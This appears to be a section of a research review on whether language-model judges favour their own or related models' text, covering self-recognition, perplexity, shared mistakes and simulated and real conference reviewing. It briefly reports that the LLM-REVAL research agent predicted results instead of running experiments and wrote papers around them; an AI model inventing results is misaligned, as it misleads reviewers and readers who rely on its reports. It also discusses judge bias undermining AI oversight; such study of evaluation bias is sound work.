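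Four of the nine negative results are also hard to interpret. Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo had baselines of 11% or less, whereas a judge that ignored position would be near 50%. Most of their verdicts changed with the order of the answers, so the verdicts show little about whose answers these models prefer. This problem doesn't affect the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose baseline was as high as LongCat's.

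### A small average and some large exceptions

This evidence could mean that self-preference is real but small. Żatuchin takes this view in reviewing the literature, and describes a study by Guey and Bougault (2026) that found no self-preference in four mid-tier model families. Their test could not exclude effects smaller than 13 points, and a preference close to that size would matter a great deal to anyone choosing between two papers.

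*Re-Search* (2026) provides an example closer to scientific reviewing. Models develop research ideas through a questioning game, and three of them also act as judges. After adjusting for overall leniency, each judge rated the player from its own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other judges did. These differences were much smaller than one judge's leniency towards all players, which was about 1.2 points.

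Detailed marking criteria might reduce the effect further. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 mark their own and each other's answers against a rubric. Their scores imply an own-model premium of about −0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. This comparison covers only one model from each of two families, and Awuni and colleagues cite a 2026 finding of same-family preference in rubric-based evaluation, so a rubric doesn't guarantee unbiased marking. Yang and colleagues tried a similar approach, asking the strongly biased judges to choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority choice. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

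The other reading is that the average is misleading because particular models can have large biases. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) tested eleven models that handle both images and text, adjusting for each writer's quality and each judge's leniency. All eleven favoured themselves, by an average of 2.6 points out of 100. But Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the weakest model in the study, favoured itself by 12.9 points, while the other ten averaged only about 1.6.

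*K-Bench* (2026) finds a similar contrast on requests to scientific agents, with the models' names hidden. Relative to the other judges, Grok 4.5 overrated its own work by 0.11 points and GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.83. The larger figure is about twice the gap between the top two models on the leaderboard, so a developer who used GPT-5.6 Sol as the only judge could easily pick the wrong winner. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the strictest of the three judges, so a harsh reviewer can still favour its own work.

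These readings are compatible. A panel of many models can mostly rely on the average bias being small, but a pipeline with one reviewer is exposed to that reviewer's own bias. A model's ability is a poor guide to how biased it is. The weakest model in *Composition, Not Conversation* had the largest bias, while Roytburg and colleagues found more bias in larger models. The developer would have to measure the bias for the specific model and task.

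### Papers and shared mistakes

A research paper has no answer key, but Chen and colleagues expect their findings to apply to subjective work too. They argue that self-preference comes from a model's training and so should appear on any task, which is plausible, but their experiments didn't test it. They also point out that subjective work often contains checkable claims. This second argument seems more persuasive for papers, because a reviewer could rerun the code or look up a reference even if nobody can prove that an idea is important.

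A paper as a whole can only be judged against the opinions of human reviewers, and the NeurIPS experiment showed that two human committees often disagree. If a model gives its own paper a 7 and a human referee gives it a 5, the model might be biased or the referee might be wrong. Averaging over many papers can reveal a bias, but it can't show whether a particular paper deserved its score.

A model can also overrate its own papers without favouring them. Suppose that model A doesn't recognise data leakage, an error in which test data gets into the training data and makes the results look better than they are. Say A makes this error in 20 of its 100 papers, and model B makes it in 5 of its 100. When A reviews all 200 papers, it misses every case. A applies the same standards to both models' papers, but it gives undeservedly high scores to 20 of its own and only 5 of B's.

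If B can spot leakage when it reviews, the additive model from the previous section will show an own-model premium, because A rates its own papers higher than B's reviews would predict. Roytburg and colleagues' control will show no self-preference, because A accepts leakage in B's papers too. Both results are correct, since the control isolates favouritism while the premium also includes mistakes the writer and reviewer share.

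For someone relying on the score, the mistakes matter as much as the favouritism. Qwen2.5 72B voted for its own wrong maths answers 54% of the time, which is just as harmful whether or not it would have voted for another model's wrong answers 34% of the time. Hiding the author's name or rewriting the paper in a neutral style might reduce favouritism, but neither would help A notice the leakage. Another model from A's family might also miss it if it learned from much of the same data.

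## Why the preference might extend to a model's relatives, and how far it does

When o4-mini reviews a paper by o1 in The AI Scientist, any favouritism would have to be towards a related model's text rather than its own. How likely that is depends on why models favour their own text. Researchers have proposed four explanations, and each predicts something different about text by a related model.

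| Explanation | Why the judge gives a higher score | Prediction for a relative's text |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | It identifies the text as its own | No premium, unless the judge mistakes the text for its own |
| Familiarity | It finds the wording easy to predict | A premium that grows with how predictable the wording is |
| Shared mistakes | It overlooks errors that it would also make | A premium only where the text contains those errors |
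| Inherited training | It learned from the same text as the writer, or from the writer's output | A premium that follows training history, even between companies |

### Recognising one's own text

A model might recognise its own text and favour it for that reason. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested this with news summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B each summarised 2,000 articles. The researchers then showed each model pairs of summaries of the same article, one its own and the other by another model or a person. They asked the model either which summary was better or which one it had written.

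GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 2 could only tell its summaries from the human ones. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which means they trained the finished models further on a small set of examples. After training on 500 articles, both models identified their own summaries more than 90% of the time. Their preference for their own summaries also rose, and across the fine-tuned versions it increased roughly linearly with their ability to recognize them.

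Panickssery and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning had taught the models to write better summaries, which would have justified the extra preference. Excluding a few runs that produced broken text, the new summaries got an average preference of 0.46 against the originals, where 0.5 means no preference. The team also checked whether any fine-tuning would change both self-recognition and self-preference. They trained some versions to choose the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, and others to answer "1" every time or at random. These versions showed the same linear relationship between the two scores as those trained on recognition.

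This shows that recognition and preference move together, but not that recognition causes preference. Both scores are averages of the model's confidence, and recognition training made the models more confident in their choices, which could push both scores away from 0.5 without changing which summary a model chose. Training also did not consistently strengthen the link for individual pairs of summaries. After training on 500 articles from one dataset, the correlation between recognising a summary and preferring it rose from 0.41 to 0.74 for GPT-3.5, but fell from 0.73 to 0.58 for Llama 2. Panickssery and colleagues say that their experiments support the causal claim without fully confirming it.

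If self-preference depends on self-recognition, a judge should favour a related model's text over other models' text only if it mistakes that text for its own. GPT-4 could distinguish its summaries from GPT-3.5's at least as easily as from Llama 2's, so it showed no special tendency to mistake its older relative's text for its own.

### Doubts about recognition

Models may not recognise their own text very well in ordinary use. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) tested self-recognition with a method based on security questions. Ten models each wrote questions whose answers were meant to help them identify themselves, such as a request to invent an entity and give it three unique powers. All ten models answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and each then tried to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

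When asked which of two answers it had written, Claude 3 Opus chose its own over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. In general, models picked the stronger model's answer, whether or not it was their own. The pattern was much the same when they were asked which answer they preferred. A model looking for its own answer seems to pick the one it rates best. If so, tests of recognition and preference partly measure the same thing, and a correlation between them is weak evidence about which causes the other.

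Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, gave ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, one text at a time and asked which of the ten had written it. The models answered correctly 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. About half of them never named themselves. With texts of around 500 words, 97.7% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, although these models had written only 40% of the texts. The models' written reasoning often linked these families with high quality. In one case, GPT-5 ruled out GPT-5 as the author, giving as its reason that OpenAI hadn't released it yet.

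The models did no better when they only had to say whether they had written a text. They averaged 82% accuracy on texts of about 100 words and 72% on the longer ones, while always answering "no" would have scored 90%. So there is no reason to expect recognition to improve just because a paper is longer.

These results conflict less with those of Panickssery and colleagues than they seem to, because comparing two texts is easier than identifying one on its own. When they showed the models one summary at a time, only GPT-4 had any real success, and even GPT-4 classified almost every summary as someone else's, including those it had written. An automated reviewer usually reads one paper at a time, the condition in which recognition is weakest.

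But a judge doesn't need to recognise its own text if the prompt identifies the author. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ten models scored sets of 20 story ideas that models had picked from a shared list of 200. The prompt described each set as either the judge's own selection or another language model's, and half of the descriptions were false. On a 7-point scale, a set scored about 0.4 points higher when it was labelled as the judge's own. All ten judges showed this effect, and who had actually picked the set made no significant difference.

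In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, by contrast, showing the models' actual names slightly reduced the judges' preference for their own answers. When the eight judges ranked the answers to 200 medical questions again with the model's name on each answer, the preference fell from 1.24 places to 1.15. This may be because a model doesn't always know its own product name, as GPT-5's mistake suggests.

Hiding names from a reviewer therefore probably does little to reduce the bias. Telling a reviewer that it wrote the paper is riskier, and a pipeline could accidentally do this by requesting the review in the same conversation that produced the draft.

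### Familiar wording

A judge could also favour its own text without recognising it, because it finds the wording easy to predict. Researchers measure this with perplexity. For a text of N tokens (words or word-pieces), the formula is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. If a model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives every token a quarter, the perplexity is 4. A lower number means that the text is more predictable. Perplexity depends on the model as well as the text, so the same paper can be predictable to one reviewer and surprising to another.

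Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) found in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that model judges rate low-perplexity text more highly than human raters do, whether or not the judge wrote it. They conclude that judges favour familiar text in general, and that a judge's own output benefits because it is familiar.

If this explanation is right, a judge should favor a relative's text to the extent that it can predict that text. Models that learned from similar data should predict each other's wording fairly well, though probably less well than their own. Relatives do seem to write alike. When Davidson and colleagues compared the ten models' answers for similarity, models from the same family were usually close together, except for Claude 3 Opus.

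Familiarity might also explain part of the shared preference for model-written text, because text that is predictable to one language model is often predictable to others. That part wouldn't favour any particular family. An extra preference for the judge's own family requires text that the judge can predict better than judges from other families can.

The story-idea experiment also fits this explanation. The models chose from ready-made sentences, so no judge saw its own wording. Each model still had recognisable habits, and a simple classifier identified the model behind a set 50.7% of the time, about five times the rate expected from guessing. Yet without labels, the judges showed no significant average preference for their own sets. Removing the models' own wording seems to have removed the preference, as we would expect if the preference comes from familiarity. But scoring a list of story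 ideas is very different from scoring a paper, so there may be other reasons for the result.

### Shared mistakes

In the earlier data leakage example, a relative of model A with the same blind spot would also overrate A's papers.

To study this, researchers need to know how often two models make the same mistakes. Plain agreement is misleading because two good models agree whenever both are right. Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 64% of the questions and pick the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so they should agree about 65% of the time. If they agree 80% of the time instead, the extra 15 points mean they tend to fail on the same questions or choose the same wrong options.

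According to Awuni and colleagues, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that judges favour models that function similarly to themselves. This makes it less important which company made a model, since models from different companies can behave alike and models from the same company can differ.

*Chain-of-Models* (2026) provides some indirect evidence about model families. It added misleading cues to questions, such as a claim that an expert had endorsed one of the options, and had a second model check the first model's verdict. When Qwen2.5 72B gave the first verdict, checkers from its own family recovered only a fraction of the accuracy lost to the cues. This would happen if the same cues mislead Qwen models in general, but a checker could also fail just because it is a weaker model. The experiment also measured how often checkers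 corrected errors, not how highly they scored a relative's work.

The prediction for research papers is that a judge will be too generous to a sibling's paper when it contains a mistake the judge would also make, and will otherwise treat it like any other paper.

### Inherited training

Two models can share habits and mistakes because they learned from the same text, or because one learned from the other. Developers sometimes train models on synthetic data, which is text written by another model. *Preference Leakage* (Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem this creates, which Awuni and colleagues describe as arising when the judge and the source of the synthetic data overlap.

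Suppose a developer trains a small model on GPT-4o's answers and then uses GPT-4o to judge it. The small model may score well partly because it has picked up GPT-4o's habits. The judge could also be more loosely related to the small model, such as another model trained on GPT-4o's answers or a different OpenAI model trained on much of the same data as GPT-4o.

Inherited training is one reason why two models might find each other's wording predictable or make the same errors, so it is compatible with explanations based on familiarity or shared mistakes. If it contributes to the preference, the premium should follow training history rather than brand. A GPT-4o judge might favour another company's model that trained on GPT-4o's output as much as it favours a sibling, and two models with the same brand but different training data might not favour each other at all.

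A reviewer model from another company may still have learned from the writer model's output. A developer looking for an independent reviewer may be unable to tell, because companies rarely publish everything they trained a model on.

*Beyond the Surface* tries to reduce self-preference by examining style and post-training data, which developers use to teach a model to follow instructions. Bai and colleagues suggest that training on other models' output might explain why so many models named GPT or Claude as the author. They couldn't test this, and they point out that it isn't obvious why learning from GPT's text would make a model name GPT.

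### Open-weight judges and their relatives

These explanations make it plausible that judges favor models from their own family, but the size of that preference has to be measured. Awuni and colleagues provide the clearest measurement. They had judges from different families compare the same answers, so that a family's good writing would not be mistaken for bias. They used 194 open-ended prompts and four families of open-weight models. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

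An answer earned 1 if it won in both orders and 0 if it lost in both. If the judge named different winners in the two orders, each answer earned 0.5. The table shows the average support for each family's answers.

| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Family premium in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 7.6 |
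| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 3.4 |

The average premium was 6.7 points, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 8.4. Two human annotators agreed on a verdict for some of the pairs, and taking these verdicts into account didn't reduce the premium.

The size of the premium is less certain than the interval implies. When the team left out Qwen as a judge, the average fell to 3.7 points. The judges also reversed their verdict in 55.4% of pairs when the order changed, and these pairs count as ties, so they can't show any preference. On the remaining pairs, the average premium was 21.1 points. Awuni and colleagues don't treat this as a corrected estimate, since Qwen supplied many more stable verdicts than Gemma. Still, a judge with steadier preferences might have a larger premium than 6.7 points.

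Some of this apparent family premium may also come from models favoring their own answers. Awuni and colleagues say that no judge scored its own answers, but they don't say which of the two model sizes in each family wrote the answers. When the smaller models judged the same answers, the result was very similar, at 6.6 points. If either size in the study wrote the answers, one of these results must include models judging themselves.

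This study also tested familiarity directly by recording how well each judge could predict the start of each answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's family and −1.38 for the rest, which correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4. Awuni and colleagues then added this difference to a statistical model of the verdicts. Before they did so, being from the judge's family raised an answer's odds of support by about 35%. Afterwards, it raised them by about 12%. (On the log-odds scale that the team uses, this is a fall of 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.)

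The evidence does not establish that familiarity causes 61% of the family premium. Related models might have learned the same idea of a good answer, which would make a relative's answer both easier to predict and more appealing. The team recommends an experiment that changes how predictable a text is while keeping its quality the same. The team also measured only the first 400 characters of each answer, a tiny part of what a paper's reviewer reads.

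### One-word answers to medical questions

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, measured family preference on much shorter texts. Five models answered 3,800 fill-in-the-blank questions from flashcards for German medical students, using a single word or short term for each answer. Nine models then marked the answers correct or incorrect, guided by a reference answer. The team measured bias by taking each judge's marks for its own or a relative's answers and subtracting the average marks that judges from other families gave the same answers.

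Four of the five models that judged their own answers marked them 7.9 to 16.3 points higher than the outside judges did. The fifth, Qwen3 4B, marked its own 4.4 points lower. In five of the six comparisons where a model judged a different model from its family, it marked the answers 4.0 to 11.5 points higher than the outside judges did. In the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite marked Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers 6.2 points lower.

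Philipp and colleagues calculated these bias figures by comparing each judge only with other models. They used marks from ten physicians to check each judge's overall accuracy, but not to measure bias. They also didn't adjust for each judge's leniency, so a generous judge would seem to favour its family.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.2 places higher. Terra was a harsh judge that favoured its own work, so the raw scores alone would wrongly suggest that it was biased against its own answers. The family results of Philipp and colleagues could be too high or too low for the same reason.

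The choice of families may also affect the baseline. Philipp and colleagues count Gemini and Gemma as separate families, although Google makes both. If the two share training data, Gemini judges might favour Gemma's answers and vice versa. Their marks would then raise the baseline and hide some of the bias.

Even so, a one-word answer leaves little room for style, so what related judges could share here is largely which answer they treat as correct. The reference answer should have made shared mistakes easier to detect, but the instructions also allowed correct synonyms, so a judge could still accept a wrong term as a synonym.

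### Estimating the preference for a sibling

The medical study behind *The Judge Is Not Impartial* used two current models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. All eight answered 620 questions from practising physicians, then ranked the eight answers to each question without seeing model names. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did, and its family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did.

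The family figure includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so the research team cautions that it can't show whether siblings favour each other. But because each family has exactly two models, the two averages can be combined into a rough estimate. Let x be the number of places a judge moves its own answer up, compared with judges from other families, and let y be the same number for its sibling's answer. The own-model figure compares the judge with seven others, one of which is the sibling, while the family figure is the average of x and y:

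x − y/7 = 1.22

(x + y)/2 = 1.27

Solving these gives an advantage of about 1.4 places for a judge's own answer (x) and 1.2 for a sibling's (y). If judges treated their siblings like any other model, y would be zero and the family figure would be about 0.6. By this estimate, a sibling's answer gets more than four-fifths of the advantage a judge gives its own.

This average may depend heavily on one family. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra moved their own answers up by 2.9 and 2.2 places, compared with 0.3 to 1.2 for the other six judges. If they also favoured each other strongly, they could account for much of the sibling preference, and the estimate would be too high for the other families. The physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers, so it is also unclear how much of the preference is deserved.

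The size of the effect also varies with the type of text, so a result from one kind is a poor guide to another. When the same models judged simulated doctor-patient conversations, the own-model figure was 0.53 to 0.62 places, about half the figure for single answers.

One of the tests closest to scientific work shows no clear preference for a judge's own family. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 scored agents that explain how parts of a neural network work. Among the GPT and Gemini agents, the judges gave their own family's descriptions an average of 0.575 and the other family's 0.590. On a separate measure of task accuracy, they gave their own family 0.815 and the other 0.760. These averages mix any preference for the judge's own model with any preference for its relatives, because one of the agents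 GPT-5.4 scored also ran on GPT-5.4.

### How well the explanations fit

Recognition is the weakest explanation for judges' preference for related models. The medical judges favoured related models' answers without seeing any names, and showing the names slightly reduced their preference for their own answers. Recognition could produce the sibling preference only if judges mistook their siblings' answers for their own nearly every time. That is hard to believe, because the models in Bai and colleagues' study identified authors no better than chance.

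Familiarity is the explanation with the most direct support. Awuni and colleagues measured it alongside the verdicts, and their measure accounted for much, but not all, of the family premium.

The German medical answers are better explained by shared mistakes than by a preference for style. They don't rule out familiarity, because the term a judge would have put in the blank is also the most predictable one for that judge. Inherited training is consistent with all of these results, but none of the three studies of related judges varied how the models were trained, so they can't test that explanation.

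None of these studies scored research papers, which are much longer than the texts they used. In a system like The AI Scientist, a paper also combines work by several models. When o4-mini reviews a paper written up by o1, the familiar wording would come from o1. A shared mistake could enter much earlier, because o3, another OpenAI model, proposed the idea and criticised the code.

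## What reviews of whole papers show

*LLM-REVAL* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match to a pipeline like The AI Scientist. It simulated a conference in which DeepSeek models wrote half the papers and reviewed all of them.

The study started with 100 papers that people had submitted to ICLR, ten on each of ten topics such as code generation and hallucination. A research agent used keywords from each paper to write a new one on the same subject. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, came up with the idea, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the paper section by section in the official ICLR template.

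DeepSeek-R1 then reviewed all 200 papers, playing every role. Three referees each gave a score from 1 to 10, simulated authors replied, the referees scored the paper again, and an area chair added a seventh score. A paper was accepted if the seven scores averaged 6 or more. DeepSeek-R1 was reviewing its own ideas, written up by DeepSeek-V3, so the simulation could show a preference for its own work, for its model family's work, or both.

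Before the main experiment, Li and colleagues tested the reviewer on 100 human-written papers from ICLR 2025. It matched the conference's decision 73.7% of the time, and its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.50. This was easier than real reviewing because the test included no borderline papers, only rejected ones with official scores of 4 or less and accepted ones with 6 or more.

In Lu and colleagues' test on 500 ICLR 2022 papers, GPT-4o's scores correlated at only 0.18 with the average human score. They point out that two human reviewers' scores correlated even less, at 0.14. But an average of several reviewers' scores is less noisy than one reviewer's score, so anybody's scores will match it better. If two reviewers correlate at 0.14, one of them should correlate at about 0.21 with the average of three others, slightly better than GPT-4o did.

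The main experiment gave these results:

| | Human-written papers | Model-written papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Share accepted | 49% | 78% |
| Higher score in a pair on the same keywords | 26% | 66% |

### How 0.28 points changed the acceptance rate

A difference of only 0.28 on a ten-point scale could move acceptance from 49% to 78% because DeepSeek-R1's scores were bunched closely around the cut-off.

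The acceptance rates give a rough idea of how closely the scores cluster. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.37, and we allow for an average of seven whole numbers moving in steps of one-seventh, about 78% of papers from a group averaging 6.21 would reach 6, compared with about 51% from a group averaging 5.94. Under the same assumptions, the model-written paper would win 65% of the pairs and lose 25%, very close to the real figures. A difference of 0.28 points is large relative to this spread, at about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

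If the scores had been more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1, the same two averages would have produced acceptance rates of about 50% and 61%. The cut-off matters too. With a cut-off of 5, nearly every paper of both kinds would have been accepted, and with a cut-off of 7, hardly any would.

The 29-point difference in acceptance is therefore specific to this conference, but a different cut-off wouldn't necessarily protect human authors. Real conferences have limited space and take the papers they rank highest. If this one had taken the top-ranked 30% of the 200 papers, model-written papers would have filled about 70% of the places, assuming the same bell curve.

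### Were the model-written papers better?

To check whether the model-written papers deserved their higher scores, Li and colleagues asked 13 people with graduate-level training in computer science to compare 15 pairs of papers, without telling them who had written each one. Two people judged each pair. They preferred the human-written paper in 17 of the 30 judgments (56.7%) and the model-written one in 10, and called 3 a tie.

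The 17 to 10 split doesn't show that the human-written papers were better, because coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. The stronger result is the disagreement with DeepSeek-R1, which had scored the model-written papers in these pairs 0.8 points higher on average. People agreed with that ranking in only a third of their judgments.

However, Li and colleagues chose the 15 pairs with the largest score differences. A noisy reviewer's most extreme scores tend to include its worst mistakes, so people would probably have disagreed with DeepSeek-R1 less often on 15 random pairs. It could have overrated the other 85 model-written papers by much less, if at all.

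However, the team also removed figures and appendices from the human-written papers to avoid giving away the authorship. That probably made the papers look worse, but people still chose them more often.

The research agent didn't run any experiments for the model-written papers, because they would have taken too long. It predicted the results and wrote each paper around them. A referee who knew this would presumably reject all 100 papers. An agent that invents its results can also make them neat and favourable, which could explain some of the extra points. This explains less easily why people were less impressed by the same invented results, unless they were better at spotting implausible ones. The AI Scientist runs its code and has to report the actual results, so its papers may not get the same advantage.

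### Polished writing and a positive tone

If the reviewer prefers model-written prose, it should score a human-written paper higher after a model rewrites it. Li and colleagues had a model polish human-written papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the content the same. The average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 after the model had polished 40% of the text.

That increase of 0.25 is nearly as large as the original difference between human-written and model-written papers. But the polished papers started at 5.69, well below the average of 5.94 for all 100 human-written papers, and some of them may have scored low by bad luck. Their scores would tend to rise on a second review even without any changes. However, scores also rose as the model polished more of the text, which luck wouldn't explain. DeepSeek-R1 would have to score the unpolished papers twice to show how much of the 0.25 came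 from the polishing.

The model-written papers were shorter than the human-written ones, at about 4,600 words against 5,500, and used shorter sentences. Their vocabulary was also more varied. On average, 43% of the words in a model-written paper were distinct, compared with 26% in a human-written one. This pattern differs from the preference for long answers that other researchers have found in model judges.

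Tone may also matter. Human-written papers scored lower when their abstracts contained more words such as "bias", "risk" and "failure". Among the model-written papers, whose abstracts stayed positive throughout, those with more of these words scored higher. Li and colleagues conclude that the reviewer scores papers lower for critical statements. But this is only a correlation, and papers about risks and failures may differ from others in more than tone.

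### The same papers with other reviewers

DeepSeek models both wrote and reviewed the papers, so family favouritism could explain the whole result. Li and colleagues' appendix provides a check, in which GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reviewed the human-written and model-written papers on three of the ten topics.

| Reviewer | Human-written papers | Model-written papers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
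| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.91 | 6.17 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 5.99 | 6.17 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 5.86 | 6.21 | 0.35 |

All three reviewers gave the DeepSeek papers higher scores. The two outside reviewers preferred them by an average of 0.265 points, almost exactly the same as DeepSeek-R1's 0.26, so the estimated premium for DeepSeek's own text is about zero. (The team also used Qwen3 as a reviewer, but reports its scores only for papers that went through revision.)

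Three topics provide about 30 papers of each kind, and if their scores vary as much as in the main experiment, each difference in the table could easily be off by 0.1 or more. A family premium of 0.1 could therefore go undetected. But there is no sign of one, and reviewers from three families share most or all of the preference. They may all like model-written text, or they may all fail to notice invented results.

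### Model-assisted papers at real conferences

Real conferences provide far more data, because many authors and referees now use language models. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML.

They estimated how much of each text came from a model by comparing its word frequencies with those of human writing and of text by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They counted a paper or review as model-assisted if the estimate was over 15%. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, the average scores were:

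| | Human review | Model-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| Model-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

Model-assisted reviews were more generous to every kind of paper, but they seemed especially generous to model-assisted ones. Sharma and colleagues measured this with a regression:

rating = β₀ + β₁ × (assisted paper) + β₂ × (assisted review) + β₃ × (both) + subject area

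This works like the additive model from earlier. β₁ is the writer effect, β₂ is the judge effect, and β₃ is the extra score when a model helped with both the paper and the review. The estimate of β₃ was +0.376, with a 95% interval from 0.221 to 0.532.

The regression compares reviews of different papers, so β₃ could reflect differences between the papers. Sharma and colleagues therefore looked at the 10,945 papers that had at least one review of each kind. Among these, the model-assisted reviews were 0.244 points higher for human-written papers and 0.340 points higher for model-assisted ones. The difference between these increases was 0.096 points, down from 0.376, and the evidence that it was above zero was weak (p = 0.058).

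The study attributes the remaining difference to leniency towards weak papers. It used one human review of each paper to judge quality, then compared the other reviews. When that human review gave a paper 3 or less, model-assisted reviews scored it 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human ones did. For better papers, the two kinds of review gave similar scores. Model-assisted papers were more likely to be weak, so they benefited from this leniency more often.

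Their figures allow a rough check of this explanation. About 52% of the model-assisted papers were in the weak group, against 28% of the human-written ones. If model-assisted reviews added 0.45 points to every weak paper and nothing to the others, they would add about 0.23 to the average model-assisted paper and 0.12 to the average human-written one. The difference is 0.11, enough to account for the whole 0.096.

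The rest of the original 0.376 disappeared when the team compared reviews of the same paper, so it probably came from differences between the papers that received model-assisted reviews and those that didn't. Leniency towards weak papers can't account for it.

When Sharma and colleagues compared papers of similar quality, the extra generosity was +0.038 in the weakest of the four groups, +0.082 and −0.090 in the next two, and +0.369 in the strongest. None of these figures was significant, and the one for the strongest group is based on only 29 model-assisted papers. The average across the four groups, weighted by the number of model-assisted papers in each, is about +0.05. A separate regression for papers of middling quality still gave about +0.5, but it again compared different papers.

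### A null result with a wide margin

The team also repeated the regression for accepted papers only. The extra generosity fell to +0.134 and was no longer significant. This is limited evidence against a preference, because the 95% interval (−0.120 to 0.387) still included the original estimate of 0.376. Only 164 pairs of accepted papers and reviews had model assistance on both sides.

The main text also describes the NeurIPS and ICML results as null, but the appendix gives a significant effect of +0.183 for NeurIPS 2025, with an interval from 0.017 to 0.348. NeurIPS used a six-point scale that year, on which scores vary much less, so relative to that variation the effect is about as large as the +0.376 at ICLR. It could still be due to chance, since the team ran several such tests, or it could reflect differences between papers, as the ICLR figure did. The estimates for NeurIPS 2024 and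 ICML 2025 were also positive, but not significant.

The safest conclusion is that there is no good evidence of a preference for model-assisted papers at ICLR, though a small one could still exist. The data also can't show whether sharing a model family raises scores, because the word-frequency method estimates how much of a text came from a model but not which model.

### GPT-4o as the only reviewer

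A person who uses a model to write a review may still choose the score. To exclude this human influence, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review several hundred papers from 2025 by itself, using the prompt template from The AI Scientist. They then calculated how much higher its scores were than the human reviewers' scores for the same papers.

| Papers | Scale | GPT-4o minus human, model-assisted papers | GPT-4o minus human, human-written papers | Difference |
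|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, all | 1–10 | 2.248 | 1.623 | +0.625 |
| ICLR, accepted | 1–10 | 0.674 | 0.712 | −0.038 |
| NeurIPS | 1–6 | 0.408 | 0.383 | +0.025 |
| ICML | 1–5 | 0.774 | 0.759 | +0.015 |

GPT-4o gave almost every ICLR paper a 6 or a 7, whatever its quality. A reviewer like this will appear lenient towards any group of papers that people consider weak, so the +0.625 in the first row may not reflect favouritism, even though it is large and statistically significant.

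Human reviewers at ICLR scored model-assisted papers 0.97 points lower than human-written ones. Compared with them, a reviewer that gave every paper 6.5 regardless of its content would appear to favour model-assisted papers by 0.97 points. GPT-4o appeared to favour them by only 0.625 points, so it must have scored them about a third of a point below the human-written papers. Its scores put the two groups in the same order as the human scores did, but with a much smaller gap. The size of GPT-4o's gap is approximate because the 0.97 comes from two years of ICLR papers, not from the ones GPT-4o reviewed.

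The accepted papers are more informative, because people gave the two groups similar scores. GPT-4o also scored them similarly. The method for detecting model assistance relies on words that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o use often, so GPT-4o was probably reviewing some text from its own family. A strong preference for that text should have shown up in its scores. The test would miss a weaker preference, though, because a paper could count as model-assisted even if people wrote most of it.

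For research agents, the compressed scores may matter more than the lack of self-preference. GPT-4o scored human-written ICLR papers an average of 1.6 points higher than human reviewers did, and the gap was largest for the weakest papers. If a research agent writes weak papers, a reviewer like this will inflate their scores a lot, even without favouring the agent.

A model's leniency can also change with its role. GPT-4o, which was too generous as a referee, was too harsh when Sharma and colleagues asked it to make the area chair's decision on 230 ICLR papers. Given the human reviews, it recommended accepting 19.1% of the papers, while the conference had accepted 46.5%.

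### ICLR 2026

Pangram, which sells software for detecting model-written text, ran its detector on about 19,000 papers and 70,000 reviews from ICLR 2026. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that 21% of the reviews were written entirely by models. Papers with more model-written text received lower scores, and Emi presents this as the opposite of the earlier finding that model judges prefer model-written text.

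The two findings are compatible because Pangram's scores come from all reviewers, many of them people, and the comparison doesn't adjust for quality. Emi suggests that authors who let a model write most of a paper may also have put less work into the research. Model-assisted ICLR papers from 2024 and 2025 also had lower raw scores under both kinds of review.

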